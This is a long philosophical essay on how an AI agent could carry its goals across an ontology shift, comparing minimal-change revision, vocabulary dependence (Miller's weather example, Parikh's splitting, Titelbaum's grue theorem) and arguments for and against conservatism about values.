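*ASPECT* (2026) requires an exact match to preserve rewards as well as the effects of actions. The reward requirement would break the tie between maps if the new states already had rewards. In an ontology shift, the new states have no rewards until the map supplies them, so any map meets the reward requirement.

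### When a translation is bound to exist

De Blanc's method always returns an answer, even if the two models have almost nothing in common. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the designer describes the things the goal refers to, and the agent looks for variables in its learned model that fit the description. To keep John Smith healthy, for example, the agent must recognise both John Smith and health. This approach can fail openly, because the agent may find nothing that fits. That seems better for the medieval physician, who should learn that there are no humours rather than be given their nearest equivalent.

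Stuart Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, suggests a way to measure how severe a shift is. Given a relation that pairs old possible worlds with new ones, the measure is the total amount by which the probabilities in the two models would have to change for them to agree perfectly. If the old model gives two worlds 0.6 and 0.4, and the new one gives their counterparts 0.7 and 0.3, the measure is 0.2. *Generalised models*, which sets out the definition, takes the relation as given. This is often realistic. Physicists, for example, knew that relativity roughly agrees with Newton's mechanics at low energies. But the measure takes no account of value either. A disagreement about improbable situations adds little to it, even if the agent would bring those situations about in pursuing its goal.

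In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one model is certain to have a translation in another. They consider an old model and a new one that make the same predictions about two sets of observations. Each model has a hidden quantity that accounts for everything the two sets have in common. They prove that the old quantity is a function of the new one, whatever the new one is, exactly when the agent could work out the old quantity from either set alone.

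If both sets of observations reveal the old quantity, it is part of what they have in common, so the new hidden quantity must contain it. Conversely, a new model could use either set as its hidden quantity, so a concept that one set doesn't reveal might be lost. If the conditions are only approximately true, a version of the theorem still holds, and the new quantity leaves little uncertainty about the old one.

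The lamp fails the condition because no reading shows whether it is lit. Temperature meets it, and is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. Any large part of a gas in equilibrium shows the temperature of the whole, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one part by examining another.

This is encouraging for the agent with the temperature goal, which could use readings from thermometers in two corners of an ordinary room as its two sets of observations. Any new model that predicts the same readings and explains why they agree would then determine the old temperature, at least approximately. The theorem doesn't cover very cold helium, because the classical and quantum models make different predictions about it.

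## Does the old vocabulary decide which change counts as smallest?

The theorem about natural latents identifies some concepts that an agent can recover from any adequate new model. For everything else, the agent still has to choose among possible translations, and the minimal change principle tells it to choose the closest. But nearly every measure of closeness works from a list of items, such as basic sentences, pairs of options or states of a model. The agent drew up that list in the terms of its old ontology, which suggests an objection to the whole proposal:

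1. To find the smallest change, the agent needs a measure of change.
2. Any useful measure depends on which terms the agent treats as basic.
3. The agent's basic terms come from the ontology it has just rejected.
4. So the smallest change protects accidents of the old description.

A measure of change is hard to avoid, though it needn't involve numbers. We could call one change smaller than another if it gives up only part of what the other gives up. But by Rott's first observation, this test never ranks two conflicting revisions if it covers every sentence. It can rank them if it covers only basic sentences, but then the agent has to decide which sentences are basic.

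### One goal in two vocabularies

The best-known argument for the second premise comes from a 1970s debate about how to define what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. Pavel Tichý and others proposed, roughly, counting each theory's mistakes. David Miller replied with an example about the weather, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. The example concerns theories, but it works just as well for goals.

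Suppose an agent wants tomorrow to be hot, rainy and windy, and then learns that heat is impossible. If it measures closeness by counting the features it gives up, the nearest remaining goal is a cold, rainy and windy day, which gives up only the heat.

Now we describe the same weather in different words. A day is Minnesotan if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, so a Minnesotan day is either both or neither. A day is Arizonan if it is hot if and only if it is windy. The old goal is then a hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan day, since those are exactly the days that are hot, rainy and windy. But the count comes out differently:

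| Weather without heat | Changes to hot, rainy, windy | Changes to hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| rainy and still | 2 | 2 |
| dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| dry and still | 3 | 1 |

In the new vocabulary, the agent should aim for a cold, dry, still day, which was the worst of the four in the old vocabulary. If the basic terms are instead "hot", "Minnesotan" and "windy", the nearest goal is a cold, dry, windy day. If they are "hot", "rainy" and "Arizonan", the nearest goal is a cold, rainy, still day. So each of the four remaining kinds of weather is nearest in some vocabulary.

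"Minnesotan" is defined using "hot" and "rainy", but "rainy" can also be defined using "hot" and "Minnesotan", because a day is rainy exactly when it is hot if and only if it is Minnesotan. Someone who grew up with the new words would therefore see "Minnesotan" as simple and "rainy" as the artificial compound. There may be good reasons to prefer "rainy", but logic alone can't supply them.

Counting every property, instead of a chosen few, doesn't help either. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) works through a similar reversal with only two basic properties and connects it to Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem", on which a swan is as similar to a duck as another duck is. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible kinds of day. If any set of kinds counts as a property, there are 2⁸ = 256 properties, and any two different kinds of day agree on exactly 128 of them. If all the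 properties count equally, every kind of day other than the goal is equally far from it. The same thing happened when we counted every sentence about the diner's ranking of restaurants.

The weather example is limited because the agent's goal picked out one kind of day and didn't rank the others. If the agent had ranked all eight kinds, it could have chosen the best one left, however the days were described. Vocabulary matters only when the agent has to extend its existing judgements or give some of them up. An ontology shift usually requires one or the other, since the new states were never in the old ranking.

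### Two dining rooms

Even an agent with a complete ranking has a similar problem, because the size of a change depends on how the agent divides up its options. When the diner who ranked A ≻ B ≻ C came to prefer Chinese food (C) to Afghan (A), the orders B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B tied at two reversals each. Suppose a booking app now lists the Chinese restaurant's two dining rooms separately, as C₁ and C₂. The diner barely distinguishes them, so her old order is A ≻ B ≻ C₁ ≻ C₂, and she now prefers both rooms to the Afghan restaurant.

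Reaching the order BCA takes three reversals, because she moves the Afghan restaurant below three other entries. Reaching CAB takes four, because she moves two Chinese entries above two others. The two orders are no longer tied, and BCA is the smallest change. If the app had instead listed two rooms at the Afghan restaurant, CAB would have been the smallest change, with three reversals to BCA's four.

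| How the app lists the restaurants | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| one entry each | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chinese restaurant twice | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Afghan restaurant twice | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Bangladeshi restaurant twice | 3 | 3 | 5 |

If the three restaurants have a, b and c entries, BCA takes ab + ac reversals and CAB takes ac + bc, so BCA is the smaller change exactly when a is less than c. CBA takes ab + ac + bc, so it is always the largest change. The listing affects only the choice between BCA and CAB, but that choice determines where the diner eats when all three are open.

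Measuring the distance between utility functions still makes the result depend on how the options are listed. With utilities of 10 for the Afghan restaurant, 4 for the Bangladeshi and 0 for the Chinese, this measure favoured CAB, because the Afghan and Chinese restaurants met at their average, 5, which is above 4. If the Chinese restaurant is listed twice, the Afghan entry and the two Chinese entries meet at about 3.3, which is below 4, so she moves to BCA.

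She could correct for this by giving each Chinese dining room half the weight of a restaurant. But she would need to know that the two rooms are one option for her purposes, and the conservation fund didn't know this about its three newts. She could do it more automatically by weighting each pair of options by the product of their probabilities. Splitting an option then makes no difference, because the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole. Oddly, though, this method protects her preferences between dinners she is likely to have, even if she cares much more about the unlikely ones.

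### Ignoring the description altogether

There are measures that redescription can't affect, but they are almost useless, so using only those would be a poor remedy if the choice of description causes the trouble.

Suppose a distance d between possible worlds stays the same however we permute the worlds. If u and v are different worlds, and so are x and y, then some permutation moves u to x and v to y, so d(u, v) must equal d(x, y). All pairs of different worlds are therefore the same distance apart, so d depends only on whether two worlds are the same or different.

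This is the "drastic" distance that Haret and Wallner considered for preferences. For beliefs, *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015) equates revision by drastic distance with the amnesic full meet revision of the original AGM theory. Likewise, the agent with the weather goal becomes indifferent among all four kinds of cold day.

The Hamming distance between two worlds is the number of basic features on which they differ. It stays the same if the agent swaps the names of its features or replaces a feature with its opposite, such as "rainy" with "dry". With three features there are 3! × 2³ = 48 ways to do this, but there are 8! = 40,320 ways to permute the eight kinds of day. That gives 40,320 / 48 = 840 vocabularies of three terms that differ in more than labels, and each has its own Hamming distance.

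In *Lost in Translation*, Marquis and Schwind studied the same trade-off in propositional logic. They call an operator language independent if it is robust to translation of the symbols, and they compare several families of translations. An operator can satisfy the usual rationality postulates and still lack the most basic nontrivial form of this robustness. Operators based on the Hamming distance always have the basic form. Those based on the drastic distance are more robust, but they make the agent forget more.

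A less extreme version would ignore only redescriptions that preserve some independent structure, such as how one state leads to another, as De Blanc's method for matching two models does. A similar approach might help with the weather example. If hot days often turn cold while the rain and wind continue, then a hot storm and a cold storm are neighbours in a sense that doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. The new ontology can also supply this structure, so the agent needn't rely on the old one.

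However, causally close states can differ greatly in value. Flipping a single switch may cut a hospital's power. Where the structure is symmetrical, as with the lamp in the sealed room, the agent still has no way to choose.

### Dividing a language by subject

The drastic distance seems wrong because it lets an error about one subject destroy beliefs about another. In *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, Parikh (1999) turned this objection into a formal condition. For example, if someone learns she was wrong about where her children are, she has no reason to change her beliefs about a coming election in India.

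Parikh says that a set of beliefs splits if we can divide the language's basic terms into groups and derive all the beliefs from sentences that each use terms from only one group. For example, the belief "p and (q or r)" splits into one part about p and another about q and r. Parikh proves that every set of beliefs has a unique finest splitting, which divides the terms as far as possible. The new axiom requires that news about one part not change the beliefs in the other parts.

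In one of Parikh's examples, someone believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, then meets Susan and finds that Susan isn't beautiful. They should still believe that Barbara is rich. This would be different if they had thought that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, because then the two beliefs would not split.

The axiom excludes amnesic revision, which the AGM postulates allow, but it still permits measuring change by counting features. *Conditionals and modularity in general logics* (2010) proves that revision by Hamming distance splits by subject as Parikh wanted. If the old beliefs and the news both divide between two separate vocabularies, we can revise each part on its own and combine the results.

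The finest splitting of a goal is unique only once we have chosen the basic terms, so it doesn't settle on its own which features to keep. The goal of a hot, rainy and windy day splits into three parts, one for each feature. The news concerns only heat, so by Parikh's axiom the agent should keep the rain and the wind. But the same goal also splits into "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", and the news still concerns only heat. The axiom now requires the agent to keep "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", and therefore to aim for a cold, dry, still day.

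Parikh knew this and gave an example where an unusual choice of terms is the sensible one. Two children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to the cinema together, and their parent believes that neither is home yet, then learns that Uma is home. If the basic terms are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", the news concerns only Uma, so the parent should go on believing that Vikram is out. If the terms are instead "Uma is home" and "they are both home or both out", the parent keeps the belief that they are together and concludes that Vikram is home too. The second vocabulary is better here, although its second term is a biconditional, like "Minnesotan".

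The axiom also has little effect when the news connects several subjects. Parikh describes someone who believes that one country is hot and another is cold, and then learns that they have very similar climates. She has to give up at least one belief, and the axiom protects neither because the news concerns both countries. Parikh's sample procedure, which shows that the axiom is compatible with AGM, discards all the old beliefs in the affected part when the news contradicts them. An ontology shift may affect every subject the agent has a view on, and then the axiom would allow the agent to discard all its old beliefs.

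### Looking for the real categories

The third premise, that the basic terms must come from the rejected ontology, is not always true. The new ontology has its own terms, and the agent could count changes in those. Some philosophers would go further and say that certain categories "carve reality at the joints". If "hot", "rainy" and "windy" correspond to real properties and "Minnesotan" doesn't, the agent should count changes in the real ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong thought that we find out which properties are real through developed science, so our best guide would be the basic terms of our best fundamental physics.

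Measuring change in the new vocabulary would free the agent from its old one, but it has several drawbacks. One is that the agent has to state its old goal in the new terms before it can measure how far a new goal is from it. This is easy in the weather example, because the words of each vocabulary can be defined in the other. It is impossible for the medieval physician, because modern medicine has no terms for saying that the four humours are in balance.

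A single theory may also allow more than one choice of basic terms. One can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as basic, or with mass and momentum. An agent that accepted the theory completely would still have to choose between them before it could count changes.

Fundamental categories may also be the wrong ones for values. If we counted changes in the positions of particles, pushing a wardrobe across a room might be a larger change than stopping a person's heart. People care about friendships, gardens and weekends, none of which is likely to appear in fundamental physics. A realist could reply that there are natural categories at higher levels too, and that biology or psychology might supply better ones. But the agent then has to choose a level, and physics doesn't determine which level the agent cares about.

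Another problem is how anyone could discover which categories are real. Titelbaum (2010) raises this problem about evidence in *Not Enough There There*, starting from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. A thing is "grue" if it is green and has been observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and has not been observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two claims make different predictions about emeralds that nobody has examined before that date.

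Titelbaum generalises the puzzle with a theorem about rules for deciding which of two hypotheses the evidence favours. Suppose neither hypothesis follows from the evidence or conflicts with it, and there are no other special logical relations among the three. Then we can always find a language, rich enough to express everything relevant, in which swapping some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. A rule based only on the form of the sentences therefore can't favour either hypothesis, so any rule that does favour one must treat some properties as special before any evidence comes in.

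Suppose a deliberately silly rule ranks hypotheses higher the more predicates they affirm. In a language with the predicate "open", it ranks the hypothesis that a door is open above the hypothesis that it is closed. If the language has "closed" instead, the ranking reverses. The argument about permuting worlds is closely related to Titelbaum's theorem, since it shows that a measure that treats all properties equally can't rank one revision above another.

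Titelbaum imagines an agent called Pedro who tries to learn from experience which properties deserve special treatment. Pedro can't tell what the evidence favours until he has a list of the special properties. But the evidence doesn't entail any such list, so to choose one he has to know which list the evidence favours. It doesn't help if he adjusts the list and his judgements about evidence together until they fit. Suppose a second person does the same, starting with "grue" wherever Pedro has "green". If the two end up with different results, the method hasn't found an objective answer. If they agree that green is special, something in the method itself must have favoured green over grue.

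Pedro could instead trust whichever terms have been in use longest, which might appeal to a conservative agent. Titelbaum's counterexample comes from the end of the eighteenth century. When Lavoisier introduced the word "oxygen", chemists had been using "phlogiston" for much longer, so preferring established terms would have kept the wrong one.

The agent might also admit that it is uncertain which properties are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if we could assign probabilities to the candidates, we could use them to weight the different distances. Suppose the agent with the weather goal gives 0.7 to "hot, rainy, windy" and 0.3 to "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan". The average distance to a cold day with rain and wind is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. For a cold day with neither it is 2.4, and for a cold day with only one of them it is 2, so the agent should still aim for the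 rain and wind.

This seems a reasonable way to act on a well-founded opinion about the categories. But if the two vocabularies are equally probable, all four averages are 2 and the agent is indifferent. It is also indifferent if all 840 vocabularies are equally probable, because the average then gives no property special weight and must behave like the drastic distance. An agent that is completely uncertain about its categories therefore keeps no more of its goal than one that refuses to rely on any.

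### Closeness within a conceptual system

Titelbaum suggests giving up the idea that evidence favours hypotheses objectively, and letting what it favours depend on facts about the agent. This is a serious concession about evidence, because two people with the same evidence could then reasonably disagree about what it supports. It is less serious for values, since we would expect the best replacement for a goal to depend on whose goal it was.

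In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated*, Raclavský argues that closeness to the truth is relative in a similar way. On his view, a theory is close to the truth only relative to a conceptual system, just as a number gives a length only relative to a unit. A theory can therefore be closer to the truth than its rival in one system and further from it in another, without contradiction.

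Raclavský, following Tichý, also accuses Miller of equivocating by treating "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" as basic when he counts and as derived when he translates. If the two terms are independent basic concepts, the new distances are correct, but no definitions connect the two systems, so nobody can say that they describe the same weather. If we instead define the two terms using the other three, we should replace them with their definitions before counting, and then the reversal disappears.

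This is a good answer for the agent with the weather goal if its basic concepts really are "hot", "rainy" and "windy". It should then aim for a cold day with rain and wind, and it can ignore other ways of describing the weather.

But Raclavský's reply doesn't tell an agent that is replacing its concepts which ones should be basic. Tichý's version makes the difficulty worse, because on it a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities are next to it. A hot storm and a cold storm are neighbours in one system but not in the other, so the two systems can't be describing the same possibilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this makes theories with different basic concepts very hard to compare. If an agent adopted a new ontology, none of the new states would be identical to any old one, and the agent would have no common space in which to measure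 how far its goal had moved.

### What the choice of words reveals

Hansson, by contrast, has argued that it would be a mistake to require belief revision to ignore wording, because a set of sentences can convey more than the sentences jointly entail.

There is only one inconsistent belief set, the one that contains every sentence, but there are many inconsistent belief bases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation called consolidation, which makes a base consistent by removing enough of its more dispensable sentences. Suppose someone wants a holiday that is quiet, lively and cheap, then realises that no holiday can be both quiet and lively. She can drop either or both of those wishes and still want a cheap holiday. If we represented her only by the consequences of her wishes, we couldn't distinguish her from someone whose wishes about price conflicted.

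Wording can be informative even when nothing is inconsistent, as it was for Abe's and Bob's basic beliefs about the steel vote. Suppose a decorator wants red curtains and a red sofa, then learns that the only sofa she can get is green. Curtains are available in both colours. If her basic wishes are for a red sofa and red curtains, the smallest change is to still choose red curtains. If they are for a red sofa and curtains that match it, the smallest change is to choose green ones. Both pairs of wishes describe the same room, but they express different tastes, so a measure of change that ignored the wording would miss something she cares about.

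This answer is also an objection to the step from the three premises to the conclusion. A result can depend on the agent's vocabulary without depending on an accident, if the agent chose the vocabulary because it expressed what she valued. Unlike the decorator's decision to ask for matching curtains, the booking app's listing was an accident, because it depended on the software and not on the diner's tastes.

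The drawback is that the agent has to know which parts of its wording were choices. The decorator could have said "red curtains" or "matching curtains", so her choice between them is informative. The designer who gave the agent its temperature goal had no such choice, so the word "temperature" is no evidence of which of its two successors the designer would have wanted. An agent that inherits its goals as a list of sentences and knows nothing about their origin can't distinguish the informative words from the accidental ones.

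Sometimes one sentence contains both a word chosen over alternatives and a word used for lack of any. The medieval physician wanted the humours to be in balance. He could have wanted as much blood and as little bile as possible, so his choice of "balance" shows that he cared about proportion. He didn't choose the word "humours" in the same way, since his medicine offered no other account of what the body contained. We can reasonably keep "balance" and drop "humours", but then nothing specifies what should be balanced.

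## Why keep old values at all?

The medieval physician who drops "humours" but keeps "balance" might reasonably ask why he should keep "balance" at all. He could set aside his old wishes, learn modern medicine, and decide from scratch what to want for his patients. If minimal change is a good principle, something should be wrong with doing that.

### Preference conservatism

Grüne-Yanoff offers a justification for keeping old preferences when the options stay fixed. Under the principle of preference conservatism, an agent who prefers A to B, and can do so consistently with her other preferences, is justified in keeping that preference until something defeats it. Better reasons against the preference than for it would defeat it. So would equally good reasons on both sides, if she could drop the preference without becoming inconsistent. Consistency and the need to accept the new comparison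 both take priority over the principle.

Taken literally, this is weaker than minimal change, because it allows the agent to keep a preference without requiring her to. Grüne-Yanoff reads it as ruling out unnecessary changes, and supports this with three reasons: revision takes effort, preferences store past reasoning, and people need stable preferences for their identity and their plans.

The clause about defeaters allows the diner to make the larger change to CBA when the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants have similar chefs. The similarity defeats B ≻ C, so the principle no longer protects that comparison.

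An ontology shift can produce many defeaters like this, because it changes which things count as alike. Suppose a man refuses to eat mammals but eats whale, which he takes to be a fish. When he learns that whales are mammals, he sees that whale resembles beef in the respect he cared about, and this defeats his preference for whale over beef. A shift that redraws enough categories could leave few preferences for the principle to preserve. The principle also does not apply to a preference whose options no longer exist. It justifies keeping A ≻ B, but not adopting the nearest comparison in a new vocabulary.

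### What revision costs

According to Grüne-Yanoff, an agent who revises her preferences has to work out which ones to change and then change them, and both take effort. The second task is often harder, since someone can decide to give up an addiction or an appetite and still be influenced by it.

After an ontology shift, the agent has to work out new preferences anyway, because the old ones don't rank the new states. Looking for the smallest change may even take more computation than other ways of choosing them. De Blanc's method is too slow for large models, and Alechina and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of comparisons to give up can be very hard. An agent that only wanted to save effort would adopt the first workable set of values it found.

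Cravings and habits can outlast the theories that went with them. A physician who no longer believes in humours may still feel the urge to bleed a feverish patient, but the difficulty of losing that urge doesn't make bleeding any better for the patient. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, explains why with Derek Parfit's distinction between reasons for a preference that come from the thing preferred and reasons that come from the benefits of having the preference. A short child who hopes to become the world's best basketball player might be happier with another ambition, but this doesn't show that the life it aims at would be better. Similarly, the difficulty of changing a preference for A over B is a reason to want to keep it, but it isn't evidence that A is better.

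Nebel also gives an example in which switching causes no trouble. A genie offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right, and will reverse the road signs and give drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the status quo. If so, the difficulty of switching was the only reason to keep the old rule.

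### What old preferences remember

Past reasoning bears on whether A is better than B. Grüne-Yanoff suggests that when someone has forgotten why she adopted a preference, the preference can remind her that she once had reasons. Discarding it would waste the work she put into it.

After an ontology shift, the case for keeping an old value depends on what the reasoning behind it was about. Suppose a physician who no longer believes in humours still prefers willow bark to bleeding as a treatment for fever, but has forgotten why. If he once compared how his patients did under each treatment, he should keep the preference, since that comparison didn't depend on humours. He has very little reason to keep it if he inferred it from a doctrine about cooling herbs. When he can't remember which, he should trust the preference only to the extent that he thinks it came from comparing patients. The more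 his past reasoning relied on the rejected categories, the less reason he has to be conservative.

The agent with the temperature goal is worse off because it never reasoned its way to the goal. Any reasoning stored in the goal is the designer's, and the designer never considered a case in which the two quantities differ.

### Plans and identity

Grüne-Yanoff's remaining argument is that people make long-range plans and regularly check whether the expected results still suit them, which they can't do if their preferences keep changing. This is a good argument for changing one's values rarely, but not for making each change small, because one large change followed by thirty years without any disrupts a plan less than a small change every year.

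Personal identity seems a better reason to stay close to one's old values. Nebel asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player than a decent philosopher. He would need more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy to live the athlete's life. He is inclined to think that his actual attitudes can legitimately affect which life is better for him, because judging his life by completely different attitudes would be alien to him.

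This argument still applies after an ontology shift. An agent choosing new values has to judge them by its old attitudes, because it has no others. But judging by one's old values is different from staying close to them. If the physician cared above all about curing people, by that standard he should give up nearly everything else he used to want.

### Can a belief justify itself?

Philosophers have debated conservatism about beliefs for longer. McCain (2008), in *The virtues of epistemic conservatism*, defends the view that holding a belief gives it some measure of justification. Vahid (2004) is more doubtful and distinguishes three versions of the view:

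- Differential conservatism allows someone to keep a belief when a rival is equally well supported.
- Perseverance conservatism allows her to keep a belief after she has lost her original grounds for it.
- Generation conservatism holds that believing something is itself enough to provide some justification.

Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) is a well-known defence of keeping beliefs whose grounds one has forgotten. People can't keep track of the evidence for everything they believe, and trying would clutter their minds. Harman concluded that they should keep a belief until they have a particular reason to doubt it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, supporters have also used conservatism to justify beliefs based on memory and to answer sceptics.

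David Christensen objected in the 1990s that the fact that a belief is mine has no bearing on whether it is true. If an equally well-informed stranger disagrees with me, I can't settle the disagreement by pointing out which opinion is mine. I may have good reason to trust an old belief if I think I had good evidence when I formed it. But then I should trust someone else's belief just as much if they formed it on equally good evidence.

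Values differ from beliefs in that it is unclear what would show a value to be wrong. *Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism*, a forum post, points out that we can compare a forecast with what happens, but have no observable "ground truth" for normative questions. Philosophers disagree about whether there is an unobservable one. Moral realists think facts about what is good determine whether values are correct, and many followers of Hume deny this.

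If the Humeans are right, Christensen's objection is much weaker for values than for beliefs. A belief's truth doesn't depend on who holds it, but a preference may have authority over someone's choices only because it is hers. A stranger's love of Chinese food gives the diner no reason to love it too. And if nothing outside the agent makes her values right or wrong, no discovery about the world could show that her basic values were mistaken.

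However, the lack of an outside check also makes conservatism riskier. In *Conservatism, Basic Beliefs, and the Diachronic and Social Nature of Epistemic Justification*, Koons (2006) defends conservatism about basic beliefs partly by arguing that our practice of forming and testing beliefs corrects itself over time. Keeping a doubtful belief is less risky if evidence or other people will probably reveal any error. Without a similar process for values, an agent could keep a bad one forever.

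The Humean view also makes it hard to say why an agent *should* be conservative. Nebel argues that if all our reasons come from our own preferences, we can't plausibly condemn a bias towards the status quo as irrational. But we couldn't recommend it to everyone either, because an agent that wants to keep its values would have a reason to do so, while one that doesn't care might have none.

If the realists are right, old values are at best evidence of what is good. An agent can then treat them as it treats its old beliefs, and give them less weight when it learns they rested on categories that don't exist.

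### Keeping valuable things

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty. Cohen thinks we should value it as the particular thing it is. We can also value a thing because of its special relation to us. Nebel gives the example of Job, whose children die and who later receives ten more from God. However good the new children are, Job has reason to regret losing the first ones.

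Cohen wants to conserve valuable things rather than old values, and conserving a valuable thing can require changing one's values. Imagine a museum director who has always wanted as much beauty in the world as possible. If she keeps that value, she will melt down a good bronze to cast a slightly better one. If Cohen persuades her to spare the bronze, he has changed her values.

One could reply that a way of valuing can itself be an existing thing of value. Nebel applies Cohen's principle to practices and traditions, and discusses Dale Dorsey's case of Erin, who fails as a dancer, becomes a painter and comes to prefer painting. If she later learned that she could succeed as a dancer, she would lose her self-conception as a painter by going back. Nebel counts that loss as a reason to keep painting, but possibly a very weak one.

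Samuel Scheffler's view ties our reasons for preserving things to our attitudes, but it gives us no reason to keep those attitudes. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, states the view as the claim that if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it. If we stop valuing the thing, we lose that reason to preserve it.

Nebel criticises both views. Cohen's principle implies that someone has a reason to keep a pleasant sensation when she could have a more pleasant one. It also gives us some reason to preserve the new character of an Oxford college that has just become a Christian rock label, but no reason to restore its old one. Scheffler's view can't explain why we should preserve things that nobody has yet learned to value. Nebel proposes that we should preserve a thing worth caring about for its own sake when this would be good for the thing itself. That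 makes sense for a person or an ecosystem, but it is hard to see what could be good for a preference order.

Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that someone who wants the best results can agree with Cohen in many cases. If a statue's history is part of what makes it valuable, a newer statue that looks better may not be more valuable overall.

Cohen's view helps more with an ontology shift if the agent valued particular things from the start. People who loved the Thames when they thought water was an element didn't have to translate that value when they learned that water is a compound, because they could still point to the river. The agent with the temperature goal can still point to its region of space, but it cared about that region only for its temperature.

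### The reversal test

A person may think she has good reasons to keep her values when she is just attached to what is familiar. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose from the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their less reliable service, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

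Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. They ask anyone who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad whether reducing it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present level is better than those nearby. Usually only a few levels give better results than the levels around them, so it would be surprising if we were already at one. Their main example is human intelligence. People who oppose raising it rarely want to lower it.

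Suppose the conservation fund's trustees learn that the newt is three species but still value saving all the newts at 1. They don't want to raise the figure to 2 or lower it to one half. If someone asks why it should be 1, they can't give their original reason, that the newt is one species.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to answer the test:

- Evolution may have found the best level already, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
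- The cost of changing may outweigh the benefit.
- The change may risk a large loss for a small gain.
- On some moral views, what matters is benefiting people who will exist anyway, so we have no general reason to bring about different people with better lives.

In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends something like the evolutionary answer, suggesting that our attachment to the status quo may have lasting adaptive value. The trustees could say that their figure has served them well for years. But Bostrom and Ord note that a taste for sugar also served our ancestors well, until sugar became plentiful. Similarly, a value that worked well under the old ontology may work badly under a new one.

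To address the disruption that change causes, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that people compensate with a permanent gene therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave them more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. So people who object to raising intelligence only because of the disruption should welcome a rise that will happen unless someone stops it. An ontology shift resembles the end of the poisoning, because the disruption comes whatever the agent decides.

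Nebel replies that Cohen's principle can justify some preferences for the status quo. Both raising and lowering human intelligence might damage existing ways of life, and if those are valuable, we have some reason to avoid either change. This reply is less helpful to the trustees, because the newts will still exist if the fund changes its figure, and nothing of value has to disappear.

The test has a more serious limitation when the quantity is one of the agent's own values. The argument about peaks works only if the curve stays in place while the quantity changes. But trustees who value the newts at 1 will think any other figure leads to worse plans, and trustees who value them at 2 will think the same of any figure other than 2. Each group finds itself at a peak because it draws the curve using its own figure. The test can reveal a bias only if the figure can be judged by some other standard,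 such as the fund's purpose.

### Faithfulness as one weight among three

Conservatism may be easier to defend as one consideration among several. Many philosophers think that we should revise our moral views by seeking reflective equilibrium, an idea that goes back to Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a person who starts with her initial views on a subject and tries to systematise them with a few principles. Where the views and principles conflict, she adjusts each to the other until they fit.

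Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turn this into a formal model. It has a fixed stock of sentences and fixed facts about which sentences follow from which. The agent has a set of commitments C, which she accepts, and a theory T, which is a consistent set of principles. Her initial commitments are C₀. She tries to maximise

Z = α₁ · account(C, T) + α₂ · systematicity(T) + α₃ · faithfulness(C, C₀)

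where the three weights are not negative and add up to 1. Account measures how well the theory's consequences match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness falls when she drops or denies an initial commitment, but adding new commitments costs nothing. This differs from Schulte's approach, which counted additions as well as losses.

The agent first picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The score never falls, and there are only finitely many states, so the process always ends. She measures faithfulness against her initial commitments, not those of the previous step, so they keep their influence even after a long series of small changes.

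In one of their examples, an agent starts with five verdicts, a to e, which are consistent with each other. Principle P implies a, b and c but rules out d, while principle Q implies c, d and e but rules out b. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, she ends up with one of the two principles and the three verdicts it implies. Which principle she adopts depends on a random choice.

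Under minimal change, this agent would have kept all five of her verdicts, since nothing contradicted them. In the model, she gives up two of them because she values a simple theory more than complete faithfulness to her verdicts. This seems a reasonable picture of moral thinking, but it means that other considerations can outweigh conservatism even without new information.

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with these sentences and weights but random initial commitments. In 95 per cent of them, the process reached the highest possible score. Of those results, 75 per cent were also full equilibria, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. In another 500 runs, they varied the weights at random and started from the paper's four illustrative sets of commitments. This time, 88 per cent of runs reached the highest possible score, and 65 per cent of those results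 were full equilibria.

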